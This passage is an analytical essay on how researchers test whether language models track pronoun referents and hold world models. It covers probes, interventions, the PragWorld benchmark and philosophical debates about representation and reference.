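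New situations would be more informative. A text could explain that to "florp" someone is to send them a parcel they must sign for, and continue with "Paul tried to florp George but he wasn't at home". The model can't have learned any rules about florping, but it could still apply rules about deliveries. A more thorough test would use invented activities whose requirements are unlike those of any familiar activity.

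### Testing whether the answers are coherent

Another approach, used by Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ignores the activations and checks whether a model's answers fit a single state of affairs. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues found models' implicit world models to be fragile in games, logic puzzles and navigation. Li and colleagues, by contrast, reject behaviour as the criterion for having a world model.

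The two approaches complement each other. Incoherent answers are evidence against a stable representation that the model always uses, even if a probe works well, but coherent answers don't show how the model produces them. For pronouns, a coherence test could pair the usual sentence with "George wasn't available when Paul tried to call him". The model should identify George as busy after both sentences, and Paul if the sentences are changed so that George makes the call.

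PragWorld applies this idea to conversations about everyday objects. For example, one speaker asks whether someone left oranges in the garage, the other replies, and the model answers a yes-or-no question about where the oranges are. Vashistha and colleagues made seven kinds of small edit, such as adding or removing "not", swapping two objects, or changing "all" to "some" or "and" to "or". Their main score, robust accuracy, is the share of conversations for which the model answers correctly on the original and every edited version. On the 500 conversations edited by hand, the ten models scored between 14% and 49%.

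The paper concludes that the models' internal world models are brittle, but the detailed results are less clear. Many of the edits change what happened, and therefore the right answer, rather than just rewording the text. The edited versions were also only slightly harder than the originals. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 74% of the originals and 72% of the edited versions right. It did slightly better on edits that changed the answer (75%) than on edits that didn't (70%).

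Its robust accuracy of 49% looks much worse mainly because the score requires several correct answers at once. A model that got each version right 73% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four versions right only 28% of the time. So the low score doesn't show that the edits confused the model.

Some errors also come from a preference for one answer. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, had the lowest robust accuracy. It was right on 96% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 11% of those whose answer was "yes", so it evidently answered "no" to almost everything. Its answers are therefore little evidence of whether it had tracked the oranges.

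In a separate test, the researchers cut conversations off at various points and asked about the people and objects mentioned so far. The 8-billion-parameter Llama got 85% of these questions right, which suggests that it kept track of most of what it had read. The open models had at most 16 billion parameters, and the only closed one was GPT-3.5, so the results don't describe the strongest models of 2026. The benchmark does show why an average score on separate questions doesn't establish that a model has one consistent picture of a situation.

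### Tracking states and understanding them

Some researchers treat a world model as a sign that a system understands what it reads. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that tracking states with a world model isn't enough for understanding, though they don't deny that AI systems can understand things.

The main example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. The builder lays out 641 dominoes as the input, and the falling dominoes test whether 641 has any divisors other than 1 and itself. One domino never falls. A complete record of the dominoes would show that it stayed up because its neighbours never fell, and so on back to the start, but the explanation a person would want is that 641 is prime. In another example, someone can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing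 that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

The sentence about Paul and George gives a small example of this gap. A model might represent that Paul called, that the call failed and that George was unavailable, but not that the call failed because George was unavailable.

Researchers could add the missing fact, such as "641 is prime", to the state, but Gupta and Pruthi argue that if researchers may add any abstraction they like, no result could count against the theory. This is a good objection to states that researchers add after seeing the results. It is weaker if they specify the state beforehand, because their predictions could then turn out to be wrong. For example, they could predict that a certain subspace holds the reason the call failed. Swapping its contents should then change the answer to "Would the call have succeeded if George had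 been free?" but not the answer to "Who called?".

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Philosophers have a related dispute about what it takes to represent something. Most of them think it takes more than carrying information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although nothing in the tree uses them as a record of it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises another problem. In Fred Dretske's influential account, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were the same as carrying information in this sense, no representation could be wrong.

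Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these concerns into three criteria for saying that activations represent a property:

- **Information:** a probe can predict the property from the activations on new inputs.
- **Use:** the model relies on that information for its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

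Researchers test whether a model uses information by erasing it and checking whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". If they remove a noun's number, for instance, a model that gave "is" a probability of 99% should now give "is" and "are" about equal probabilities. A switch to "was" would make the output worse but wouldn't show that the model had used the noun's number.

Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it. If the activations never carry information about referents, the model doesn't represent them. The model misrepresents a referent when its activations usually carry this information, but in one sentence the later layers treat "he" as the wrong man. The test for misrepresentation is to correct the activation and see whether the answer improves.

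Suppose a model reads "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available" and answers that "he" is Paul. A probe that works well on other sentences could give three results:

- It reads "caller". If changing this to "person called" makes the model answer "George", the model had misrepresented the referent.
- It reads "person called". The model probably had the right referent but didn't use it for its answer, as with the singer who isn't a police officer.
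- It is undecided. The model may not have settled on a referent.

This test requires sentences that the model gets wrong, which most intervention studies leave out. Researchers who study only the model's successes can't tell which of these three things went wrong when it failed.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain a system's successes and failures by themselves. For pronouns, the criterion is still worth keeping as a practical test, even if it isn't part of the definition, because an account of how a model finds referents should also predict some of its mistakes.

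### What each kind of result supports

The next table gives the strongest claim each kind of result supports, if the result also passes the controls for shortcuts, random edits and unrelated changes.

| Result | Strongest claim | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A simple probe reads the referent in new kinds of sentences, and fails on the input embeddings | The model has computed information about the referent from the context | Whether the model uses it |
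| Erasing that information moves the choice of name to the model's default | The model uses the information to choose a referent | Whether a different value would produce the other referent |
| Swapping it between sentences changes the referent as predicted, while swaps that keep the referent the same do nothing | The swapped part carries what determines the referent in these sentences | Whether it holds a name, a role or a label for the person |
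| After the swap, later inferences fit the new referent and the rest of the situation stays the same | The model has a local world model that includes the referent and computes from it | How much else it represents, and in which other texts |

These results don't have to come in this order, and a failure in one row doesn't invalidate a success in another. For example, a swap can succeed even if no one has found a working probe.

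### Whether the words refer to anyone

A model that passed every test in the table might still not refer to anything outside the text. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) rejects the usual argument that a model can't do so because it has only ever received strings of symbols.

In one thought experiment, a student named Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which falsely says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved that. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano. It does so even though Luke has never met Peano, couldn't tell him from Gödel, and has only one substantive belief about him, which is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their pattern wouldn't refer to anyone.

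According to the externalist tradition in philosophy, the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model's training text has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's words could refer even if the model has no experience of the world, provided that it counts as part of such a community, but they leave open whether it does. They discuss only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to things by using them.

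If externalism about reference is right, no experiment on activations can settle what a model's words refer to, or whether they refer at all. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet like Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about "water", but the word would have referred to different liquids. Suppose both planets produced the same training text and trained identical models on it. Every probe and swap would give the same results in both models, even though "water" would refer to different things, if it referred at all.

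An intervention can show at most that the model links "he" to "Gödel" in the sentence "Peano tried to call Gödel but he wasn't available". Whether "he" refers to a real man also depends on the history of the name "Gödel".

Critics of this view mostly focus on intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) cites Saul Kripke's condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Luke plausibly has that intention, but it is unclear whether a language model does. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that training text may connect a model's words to people's earlier uses of them, but considers the externalist account incomplete.

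Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some intention of this kind may be necessary. They add that it can't be demanding, because young children successfully refer to people without being able to explain what a name is or how someone comes to have one.
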